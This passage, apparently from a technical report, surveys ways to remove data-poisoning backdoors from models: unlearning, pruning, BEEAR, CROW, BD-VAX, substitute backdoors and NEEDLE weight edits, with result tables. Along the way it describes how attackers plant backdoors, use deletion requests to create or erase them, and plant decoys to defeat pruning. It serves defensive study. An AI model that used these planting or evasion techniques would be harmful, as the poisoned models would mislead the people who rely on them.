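The number of shards limits how large the guarantee can be. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting Olmo 3's mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens 501 ways gives each model about 12 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 600 million parameters, whereas the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Larger models trained on these shards would be short of data, and the developer would have to run all 501 to answer each question.

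The problem is worse for text. The models could vote on each token, but a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways, so even clean models would often disagree, and the voting margins would be narrow.

The method looks more practical for a classifier or for a small number of large suppliers. If the rule assigns data by supplier instead of by record, each dishonest supplier controls at most one vote, however many records it contributes. Twenty-five models could then protect an answer with a clear majority against several dishonest suppliers.

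### Approximate unlearning

Most developers already have a single model that they did not build in shards. To avoid retraining it, they have to adjust its weights directly, which researchers call approximate unlearning. Many methods minimise an objective of the form

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the error on clean records, $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the error on the poisoned ones and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The minus sign makes the model worse at reproducing the poisoned records, which researchers call gradient ascent.

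Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. Two methods continued training on the remaining data, one of them with random noise in the updates. Two others changed only the last few layers, either by training them further or by retraining them from scratch. One used pure gradient ascent, and another, NegGrad+, combined it with training on clean data. SCRUB trained a student model to imitate the original on clean data but not on the poison. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrank the weights that mattered most to the poisoned records.

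The researchers poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures, and for GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. Some of the poison lowered the image classifier's general accuracy, some made it misclassify chosen pictures, and some gave the language model a backdoor. They used a fourth, harmless kind to measure leftover influence.

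No method removed every kind of poison. The best results came from plain continued training against the attack on general accuracy.

| Poisoned images | Accuracy before repair | After continued training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% | 89.24% |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% | 89.24% |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% | 89.24% |

Continued training recovered at least 80% of the lost accuracy in each case. It's a useful partial repair, although retraining did better at every reported number of epochs (passes over the data), from two to ten. Continued training typically failed against the attacks on chosen inputs, but the model still kept a respectable accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

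Other methods did much worse on general accuracy. SCRUB reached 85.48% with 750 poisoned images, but reinitializing the last layers left the model at 49.90%. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of the attack on chosen pictures but failed to do the same for the language model. Adding noise to continued training helped more with extra steps, but it lowered the language model's test accuracy by about 10%. A method that works for one attack and model could therefore be useless or destructive for another.

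### Measuring leftover influence

Privacy researchers usually judge unlearning with a membership test, which uses the model's error on a record to infer whether that record was in its training data. Most of the eight methods looked good on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test using the harmless poison.

They added random Gaussian noise $\xi$ to some of the training inputs and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they computed the gradient $g$ of the model's error with respect to the original, noise-free input, and measured how well it lined up with the noise:

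$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model had never trained on the noise, $I$ would follow a standard normal distribution and average zero. A positive average means some influence remains. The test takes one training run, whereas the strongest membership tests require hundreds of comparison models.

None of the methods fully removed this influence from the image classifier, although two reduced it substantially in the language model. A remaining trace of the noise shows that the model differs from one that never saw the records, but not that a working attack would survive, since the noise itself never caused harm. That difference matters more for privacy than for a developer who only wants the backdoor gone. For that developer, the direct tests on chosen inputs are better evidence, and most methods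 failed those too.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. They confirmed the larger shift by comparing the weights of simple classifiers trained with and without the poison. The second is that poison moves the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the updates from clean data. More clean training would then do little to undo the damage, much as Zhan and colleagues' formula predicts for a backdoor unrelated to the clean task. The evidence for this second explanation came from a linear regression. Because both tests used simple models, the explanations are plausible but not proven for large networks.

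If the direction is the main problem, a repair has to use the poisoned records themselves. Gradient ascent does this, and its mixed results suggest that the difficulty is controlling it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that links images with text. When run on real triggered examples, the method removed even a backdoor designed to resist repair. But it often went too far and damaged ordinary accuracy, so the result depended on stopping at the right moment.

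### Working from a small part of the list

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed an image backdoor when given only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, although retraining without those 50 would have left the backdoor in place.

SSD measures how much each weight matters to the listed records compared with the rest of the data, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It doesn't train on the remaining data, so the 450 undiscovered images could not restore the backdoor. SSD also seems to have benefited from how the model stored the backdoor. A few weights had ratios as high as 800, whereas none reached 200 in the model trained on confused cat and dog labels. In that model the error was spread over many weights, and SSD brought no improvement.

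The repair reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%. On a dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell by about three points. Few companies would release a model with the larger loss, but such a model might be acceptable as a stopgap during retraining.

SSD was among the methods that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, even with the full list of poisoned records. Differences between the attacks may explain the conflicting results. Goel's backdoor depended on one small visual pattern that a few weights could detect. Pawelczyk's poisoned images contained subtle changes that pushed the model towards a mistake on one particular picture, and they shared no pattern that SSD could find.

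Goel and colleagues assumed that the known images were a random sample of the poison, as a random audit would provide. A list from a single source could be less representative. For example, if an attacker used one trigger in comments and another on their own websites, a developer who found all the comments would still know little about the second backdoor.

### Results on poisoned language models

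Work from 2025 and 2026 has produced better results on language models, mostly those poisoned during fine-tuning. In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 7,192 clean examples and 799 poisoned ones to make it answer triggers with science fiction. They then gave each unlearning method about 40 poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones. Their own method uses gradient ascent, but it estimates how each example affects the others and gives more weight to those it can unlearn without harming clean answers.

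| Attack success rate | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 25.3% | 38.4% |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 22.4% |
| Retraining on clean data | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The comparison unfairly favored retraining, because the researchers removed all 799 poisoned examples before retraining but gave RapidUn only 40. If they had removed only those 40, about 760 would have remained, far more than the 30 or so that Souly and colleagues needed for a fine-tuning backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods degrade rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. RapidUn achieved a large reduction with only 5% identified, so that threshold does not always hold.

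The repaired models were still much worse than the retrained ones. A backdoor that works 15% of the time is a serious risk in an agent that many people use. The repaired models were also worse at predicting ordinary text. The repaired Llama model had a perplexity of 44.6, compared with 30.6 for the retrained one.

On a larger dataset, RapidUn fell much further short of retraining. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that it was 77 times faster, taking 0.13 hours instead of 10.01. But it lowered the attack success rate by only 29 percentage points, compared with 96.7 for retraining. The original rate must have been at least 96.7%, so the backdoor still worked on more than two-thirds of triggered prompts after RapidUn was applied.

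A lower attack success rate can also be misleading. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that gradient ascent lowers the probability of the attacker's label and raises those of other labels without making the model ignore the trigger, so the trigger may cause a different mistake instead. They therefore add the trigger to every test input and compare the repaired model's accuracy with that of a retrained one.

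Their alternative shows the model each clean text with and without the trigger, and trains it to give the same answer to both. They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on three classification tasks and three kinds of backdoor. Their method came closer to the results of retraining than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, task and backdoor. In the worst case, a Mistral model that sorted news stories, accuracy on triggered texts was 46.8% after the repair and 78.5% after retraining. The best competing method did no better in that case.

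The trigger in that case was a sentence structure, which is harder to reconstruct than a fixed word. Chapagain and colleagues estimated it from records that a clustering tool had flagged, rather than from the true list of poisoned records, and did not measure how many of the flagged records were actually poisoned. The failure could therefore have come from the flagged list, the repair method or both.

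Bias without a trigger may be easier to undo than a backdoor. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent on the records they had traced and report recovering 85.3% of the summarisers' original behaviour on average, using a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for retraining. When attackers designed their poison to evade the tracing, recovery fell to between 78% and 82%. These results fit the earlier evidence that clean fine-tuning also weakens a general preference more readily than a backdoor.

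In all these experiments, the poison was in fine-tuning data and made up a substantial share of the examples. They don't show whether unlearning would work on a few thousand poisoned documents from a web crawl after the model has gone through post-training. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison described the planted command in ordinary prose. Gradient ascent might make a model less likely to reproduce that prose without removing the command, so a developer would have to test the agent's actions as well as whether it reproduces the documents.

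### When the deletion request is the attack

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data, and regulators have sometimes extended this right to models trained on that data. A company that automates unlearning to handle these requests gives outsiders a way to change its model after training.

An attacker may aim to waste the company's money by forcing it to retrain more often. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) attacked a method that makes quick approximate updates, tracks how large the accumulated error could be, and retrains fully when it could be too large. They contributed slightly altered images that would push the error estimate up quickly when deleted. In one setting, the company could normally process 132 deletion requests before retraining, but only about eight from the attacker. The altered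 images barely changed the model's accuracy, so nothing looked wrong before the requests arrived. The experiment used simple linear models, which were still cheap to retrain fully.

Deletion can also create a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who contributed a tenth of an image classifier's training data, all of it clean. Approximate unlearning moves the weights in a direction that depends on the deleted records, so the attacker can choose which records to withdraw and find a trigger to match. After one such request, the trigger worked 72.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the deleted records were random. In another version, the attacker plants a few poisoned images whose trigger has little effect until a later deletion request strengthens it. Screening the training data would find nothing in the first case, and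 a backdoor test run before the deletion could miss the second.

An attacker might also use unlearning to remove evidence of the attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes a backdoor designed so that the attacker can later have it erased.

A company can limit these risks by capping how much of the training data any one person supplies, looking for coordinated deletion requests, and testing the model again after each round of deletions. Comparing the new model with the checkpoint from before the request would also help, but the company may have to delete that checkpoint too if the law treats the model as containing personal data.

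## Repair when only the model is available

A company that downloads a checkpoint without its training data has only the weights, perhaps a few hundred clean examples, and whatever it knows about the backdoor. Some repairs require no knowledge of the backdoor, some require knowing what kind of behaviour it causes, and some require the trigger itself.

### Pruning idle units

The best-known early repair is Fine-Pruning, a method for classifiers that Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published in 2018. It assumes that some units in a backdoored network respond to the trigger but stay idle on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the model, records each unit's average activation, and deletes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

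Fine-tuning follows pruning because an attacker can defeat pruning alone. The attacker deletes the idle units before the defender does, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and puts the idle units back as decoys. Pruning then removes only the decoys. But the backdoor now uses the same units as ordinary behaviour, so fine-tuning on clean data is more likely to disturb it. In the best cases, the combination cut the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

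How much accuracy a model loses in repair depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran Fine-Pruning on image classifiers with no working backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when they used 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when they used all of it.

Pruning has worked less well on language models. Li and Kim (2026) investigated why in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, using a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They knew exactly which weight changes had come from the poisoned training, so they could undo them in one part of the model at a time. Undoing them in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, left the backdoor working. Undoing them in all 32 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, removed it, but undoing them in fewer than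 12 consecutive feed-forward layers did not. The model had stored the backdoor many times over, so there was no small group of units to prune.

Li and Kim then compared several repairs, including their own method, BD-VAX. They used five published attacks, which they planted by fine-tuning. The defender never knew the trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Repair | Insults, 7 billion | Insults, 13 billion | Refusals, 7 billion | Refusals, 13 billion |
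|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 29% | 52% | 83% | 88% |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 13% | 44% | 66% | 75% |
| Fine-Pruning | 10% | 18% | 46% | 62% |
| CROW | 9% | 24% | 51% | 68% |
| BD-VAX | 2% | 3% | 7% | 26% |

The first column overstates how well every repair works, because three of the five attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time on that model before any repair. The refusal backdoors, which made the model decline ordinary requests, are a harder test. Fine-Pruning left them with about half or more of their original success rate.

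### Fine-tuning with extra constraints

Clean examples never activate the backdoor, so several methods try to activate something like it without knowing the trigger.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that very different triggers each shifted a model's internal activations in a fairly uniform direction. Their method looks for such a shift directly. In the first step, the defender searches for a change $\delta$ to the activations at one layer that makes the model give an unwanted answer $y_h$ instead of a safe one $y_s$, across many harmful requests $x$:

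$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[ L(F_\theta(x,\delta), y_h) - L(F_\theta(x,\delta), y_s) \big]$$

$F_\theta(x,\delta)$ is the model's output with the change in place, and $L$ is the error. In the second step, the defender trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the safe answer even with $\delta$ present, mixing in ordinary questions to keep it useful. The defender alternates the two steps until the model's helpfulness score stabilizes.

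Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with 7 billion parameters. They or earlier researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning or by poisoning human feedback. In seven of the models, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. BEEAR cut the success rate of these attacks, as judged by GPT-4, from between 76% and 95% to 7.5% or less. The repair took about six minutes, compared with up to 23 hours for a version that searched for trigger words.

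Before the repair, the eighth model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tests with the trigger, and afterwards it did so in none. No failures in 17 tests is still consistent with a true failure rate of 16%. The defender also had 1,000 insecure code samples from the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would be unlikely to have. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the attacker's goal differs greatly from the behaviour the defender is guarding against, and they leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

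CROW, which Nay Myat Min and others published in 2025, doesn't require the defender to specify the unwanted behaviour. It relies on the assumption that neighbouring layers of a healthy model represent a text in similar ways and that a trigger disrupts this. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples with slightly perturbed inputs and adds a penalty proportional to $1 - \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})$, which grows as the directions of the neighbouring layers' activations, $h_\ell$ and $h_{\ell+1}$, diverge.

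BD-VAX, the method in the last row of the table, looks for the weights that backdoors in general tend to use. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns a new, invented backdoor, while the other trains on the same clean data without it. Subtracting one from the other leaves the weight changes due to the invented backdoor, $\Delta_i$ for pair $i$. Each channel $j$ (a group of weights in a feed-forward layer) then gets a score:

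$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$

The first part of the score is high if the invented backdoors changed the channel a lot, and the second is high if they all changed it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring 3% of channels in the 7-billion-parameter model, or 8% in the larger one, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

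Agreement between backdoors seems to contribute little to the removal, although Li and Kim explain the method as finding a signature that all backdoors share. In one test on a refusal backdoor, the attack success rate after repair was 10.3% when channels were scored only by the size of the change, 10.7% with the full score, and 77.0% with agreement alone. The full score did preserve slightly more ability on general benchmarks. A defender would also have to choose how many channels to reset without being able to measure the effect on the real backdoor.

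Other methods use clean models. *Lethe* trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges its weights into the suspect model to dilute the backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to build a profile of typical backdoor changes, then suppresses only the parts of the suspect model that match. It reports better results than six other defences, including against adaptive backdoors. It also reports little loss of ability when the suspect model was clean, which matters because a company that can't detect backdoors would have to repair clean models too.

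### Planting a substitute backdoor

If backdoors in a model rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, a defender might weaken the attacker's backdoor by planting another and then removing it. Two papers from June 2026 tested this idea.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) mainly studies backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender picks a new trigger, adds it to 200 harmful requests, and fine-tunes the model to answer them. The training data also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't stop refusing altogether. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests containing the new trigger, this time paired with refusals.

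The researchers first checked whether different triggers have similar effects inside a model. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the activations, then compared the directions of these average changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

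They then planted backdoors by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, and compared repairs. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by a helpfulness score out of 10.

| Repair | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84%; 5.3 | 93%; 5.2 | 78%; 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58%; 5.4 | 88%; 5.4 | 24%; 5.3 |
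| Pruning | 75%; 5.5 | 92%; 5.0 | 71%; 5.3 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83%; 5.1 | 88%; 4.9 | 69%; 4.8 |
| CROW | 76%; 5.2 | 91%; 5.3 | 77%; 4.9 |
| BEEAR | 8%; 1.6 | 59%; 4.7 | 16%; 4.6 |
| Substitute backdoor | 1%; 5.4 | 7%; 5.4 | 2%; 5.2 |

Fine-tuning on refusals without first planting a substitute backdoor was much less effective. The full method did as well or better on Qwen and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, though Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about half a point. It also greatly reduced the success rate in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single run with 99 test prompts.

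The method failed when the substitute had a different purpose from the real backdoor. Removing a substitute that made the model insult users barely affected a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender therefore has to guess the attacker's aim or plant several substitutes, which would require more resources and might reduce the model's usefulness. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual direction.

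Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how removing one backdoor from a model affects its others. They tested six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with several backdoors. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, took a positive or negative tone, wrote one of two fixed sentences, or changed to capitals or lower case. In most of the models, they planted the backdoors by continuing pretraining for 50 steps. To remove one, they continued for another 20 steps on web text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the documents, only about 200, and leaving the text after it unchanged.

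In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text without triggers had no effect. Only the fixed-sentence backdoors stayed almost fully active after other kinds of backdoors were removed.

Two of the models, from the Gaperon family, are the only ones in these repair experiments that acquired their backdoors, one French and one German, during pretraining. In the version with 8 billion parameters, removing one language backdoor also removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added later weakened both. This last test is the closest to the situation of someone who downloads a model poisoned during pretraining and plants a substitute backdoor in it.

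These results seem to contradict Iwahana's, since here the effect sometimes spread between backdoors with different purposes. Bouger and colleagues point out that all their triggers were three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore anything of that form. This can't be the whole explanation, because Iwahana's failed test also used two triggers of the same type. But the substitute in that test produced a fixed phrase, and in Bouger's experiments removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one nearly unchanged. A substitute that changes behaviour more broadly may work better, but nobody has compared the two kinds directly.

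Bouger and colleagues could predict the spread fairly well by comparing how each removal changed the model's activations. The more closely the changes from removing one backdoor resembled those needed to remove another, the more the removal weakened the other backdoor too (average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B). But a defender can't use this as a check, because working out the changes needed to remove a backdoor requires knowing its trigger.

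*Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar repair that also starts by planting known backdoors. It found that the planted backdoors cluster with the unknown one in the model's internal representations, and further fine-tuning can then restore normal answers. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41% across several benchmarks.

### Using the trigger itself

A defender who has recovered the trigger can target the backdoor directly, most simply by inserting the trigger into ordinary prompts and fine-tuning the model to give normal answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* calls this overwrite fine-tuning. For unknown triggers, it adds an earlier stage that learns a stand-in for the trigger.

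Kim and colleagues edit the weights instead, with a method called NEEDLE that involves no further training. They collect the model's activations at each layer while it answers 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. If $\mu_t$ and $\mu_o$ are the two averages, the change due to the trigger is

$$\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$$

They subtract the part of $\delta$ that points along $\mu_o$ and scale the rest to length 1, which gives the backdoor direction $b$. The simplest edit stops each layer from adding anything to the activations along $b$. In a model backdoored to insult users, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%. But the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points, because $b$ overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse.

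NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions at each layer by comparing 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers to similar ones. If $R$ is the matrix of these directions and $W$ a weight matrix that writes to the layer's output, the edit is

$$u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions. Because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix satisfies $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so its output has no component in the backdoor direction. It also satisfies $R^{\top}W' = R^{\top}W$ because $R^{\top}u = 0$, so its output in the refusal directions doesn't change. A smaller $u$ requires a larger edit, and no such edit exists if the backdoor direction lies entirely within the span of the refusal directions.

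Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so the researchers edit layers 12 to 34 in order and correct the drift in refusal after each. On the same insult backdoor, the complete method increased harmful answers by 5.8 points instead of 14. Editing all 34 layers eliminated the backdoor in testing and increased harmful answers by only 2.1 points, but it reduced the model's general ability by about 4%.

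Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other repairs on two 4-billion-parameter models. They planted six backdoors in each by fine-tuning on data that was 17% to 50% poisoned. Two backdoors made the model insult users, two made it refuse ordinary requests, and two made it insert a secret key into code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors.

| Model and repair | Attack success rate | Same behaviour without the trigger | Loss of ability | Change in harmful answers (points) | Shift in ordinary output |
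|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 99.5% | 1.3% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 0.8% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4% | 0.3% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.0% | 0.3% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.6% | 0.5% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, none | 99.1% | 1.9% | – | – | – |
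| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | 0.8% | −2.0% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, overwrite fine-tuning | 29.6% | 0.4% | −1.9% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.3% | 0.5% | 4.5% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.8% | 0.3% | −3.9% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

The last column measures how much the repair changed the model's word probabilities on clean prompts. A negative loss of ability means that the model's ability improved. NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the model's output on clean prompts the least.

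NEEDLE's advantage over overwrite fine-tuning, the only other method that used the trigger, is smaller than the averages suggest. On the insult and refusal backdoors, overwriting left an attack success rate of 1% or less in every case, while NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. Overwriting failed on the code backdoors, where the rate stayed between 84% and 92%. But those backdoors worked only on requests for code, and the researchers fine-tuned on general prompts while giving NEEDLE coding prompts. A defender who knew the trigger and what it did could fine-tune on coding prompts too, which might close much of the gap.

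NEEDLE still has an advantage in safety. On the refusal backdoors, overwriting increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE, probably because overwriting taught the model to refuse less in general. The apparent safety gain on Qwen is less convincing because it comes almost entirely from one backdoored model, in which harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five, NEEDLE increased harmful answers by an average of 1.2 points.

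NEEDLE's small effect on ability is also a drawback, because planting a backdoor can damage a model and a repair that changes little else leaves that damage in place. In one Qwen model with an insult backdoor, average ability was 64.2% before repair, 63.1% after NEEDLE and 68.9% after BD-VAX. BD-VAX ends with fine-tuning, which probably restored some of the ability lost in the poisoned training. A company could combine the two methods by editing the weights and then fine-tuning on clean data, but it would have to check that the backdoor didn't return.

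The method also cut the attack success rate of an insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 100% to 0.5%. All these rates come from one answer to each of 200 triggered prompts, so even a measured 0% is consistent with a true rate of 1.5%. Kim and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to evade this kind of edit, or check whether a removed backdoor comes back after further training. An attacker might try to hide a backdoor among the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects. The refusal backdoors overlapped heavily with those directions, and NEEDLE's three worst results were all on refusal backdoors.

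### How far to trust the comparisons

Each comparison of language-model repairs above comes from researchers proposing their own method, which had the lowest average attack success rate every time. Results for the same repair vary widely between papers. BD-VAX left average attack success rates of 2% to 26% in its developers' tests and 28% to 38% in Kim's. BEEAR left attack success rates of at most 7.5% on harmful requests in its developers' tests and up to 59% in Iwahana's.

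CROW's results varied even more, perhaps partly because of the learning rate. Iwahana and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 and saw little effect. Kim and colleagues used the recommended 0.001, and CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma but badly damaged the model. The higher rate wasn't enough by itself, since backdoors in Qwen still worked 63% of the time. Li and Kim had also complained that some published improvements depend on very large learning rates.

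Shared benchmarks should make such comparisons fairer. BackdoorLLM, which Yige Li and others published in 2025, supplies attack datasets and scoring rules for language models, and both Kim's and Iwahana's teams used it. But Kim and colleagues found that its refusal datasets often made models refuse without the trigger, so they added 2,000 examples to make the backdoor more specific. Its scoring also relies on keywords, so in Iwahana's tests any answer to a harmful request that lacked a recognised refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, which is why the helpfulness score matters.

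Xu and colleagues audited BackdoorBench, the equivalent for image classifiers, and found a fault in how it measures the effect of repair on accuracy. For three of its 16 attacks, a setting prevented the learning rate from falling during training, so the poisoned models started out less accurate than they should have been. Fine-tuning then finished their training and appeared to remove the backdoor while improving accuracy. When they corrected the setting for one of these attacks and repeated the repairs on a practically unpoisoned model, the average change in accuracy went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

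They recommend also running every repair on an unpoisoned copy of the model. Of eight repairs they tested this way, seven reduced the copy's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it. Kim's comparison has a similar weakness because it measures ability only against the backdoored model.

Even on image classifiers, a repair's success can depend on the setup. Plain fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor in 11 of 11 runs on BackdoorBench but in only one of eight on Xu and colleagues' system, which used a slightly different network and half the share of poisoned data. A company would therefore learn more by testing repairs on a few harmless backdoors planted in its own copy of a model than by choosing the method with the best published score.

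### Removal without detection

None of these repairs guarantees that a backdoor is gone. In 2024, Shafi Goldwasser and others showed that a guarantee is possible for some simple tasks, even if no test could detect the backdoor. Their approach changes how the defender uses the model and leaves the weights as they are.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so that for any $r$

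$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

To process an input $x$ that might contain a trigger, the defender chooses $r$ at random, runs the model on $x + r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives $x$ itself. In the simplest version, each of the two inputs looks like an ordinary random one, so the attacker can't control what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with 11 independent choices of $r$ and taking the median reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about three in 100 million.

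The guarantee holds however the attacker built the model, so it also covers the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and others described in 2022. But it requires the correct answers to be close to a linear or polynomial function, or another function with a suitably simple mathematical structure. For a task that simple, a defender with enough labelled data could also train a new model. Nobody knows of a comparable way to disguise a question to a chatbot and recover the right answer from its replies.

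## Choosing between prevention and repair: cost and coverage

A defender with limited money must decide how much to spend on keeping poison out and how much on finding and removing it later. The table compares the defences by what they need, which of an attacker's aims they cover, what they cost and whether anyone would notice a failure.

| Defence | Needs | Aims covered | Main cost | How it fails | Is the failure visible? |
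|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | A trusted earlier copy | All, if the attacker alters a file after publication | Harmlessly changed files that no longer match | The original was already poisoned | No |
| Choosing suppliers and sources | Sources the defender can identify | All | Lost data, contracts and audits | A trusted source is dishonest or gets hacked | No |
| Deduplication, quality filters and rewriting | The training records | Gibberish, exact repetition and some triggers | Little extra, except for rewriting | Fluent, varied poison passes | No |
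| Poison detectors | The records and an idea of what poison looks like | Mostly backdoors with conspicuous triggers | From about 0.3% of training, plus discarded data | Too many poisoned records get through | No |
| Clean post-training | Vetted data | Bias without a trigger; backdoors that undo refusals | None beyond normal training | The clean data never contradicts the planted behaviour | Only with the trigger |
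| Scanning the model | The weights | Mostly backdoors with fixed triggers | Processor time, and staff to check alarms | The trigger or behaviour lies outside the search | No |
| Full retraining | The data and a nearly complete list of poisoned records | All | A whole training run | Too many unlisted records remain | Only with the trigger or a known bad output |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights and at least some poisoned records | Varies by method | Up to 10% of training in tests | The behaviour remains, or ability drops | Lost ability, yes; a leftover backdoor, only with the trigger |
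| Pruning, constrained fine-tuning and weight edits | The weights, a little clean data and sometimes the trigger | Backdoors like those the method was designed for | Small compared with training | The behaviour remains, or ability drops | Lost ability, yes; a leftover backdoor, only with the trigger |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Control of the software around the model | Harmful commands | Slower work and more interruptions | Harm through permitted actions, including bad advice | Blocked attempts, yes; permitted harm, often not |

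A failure of prevention usually goes unnoticed. A poisoned record that gets past a hash check or filter leaves nothing in a log, and the finished model scores normally on ordinary tests. A failed repair is easier to notice if the defender already has the trigger or bad output that revealed the problem. Limits on the model's actions can also help, since a blocked command leaves a record that may expose a backdoor no test had found.

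### The computing bill

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.0 \times 10^{22}$$

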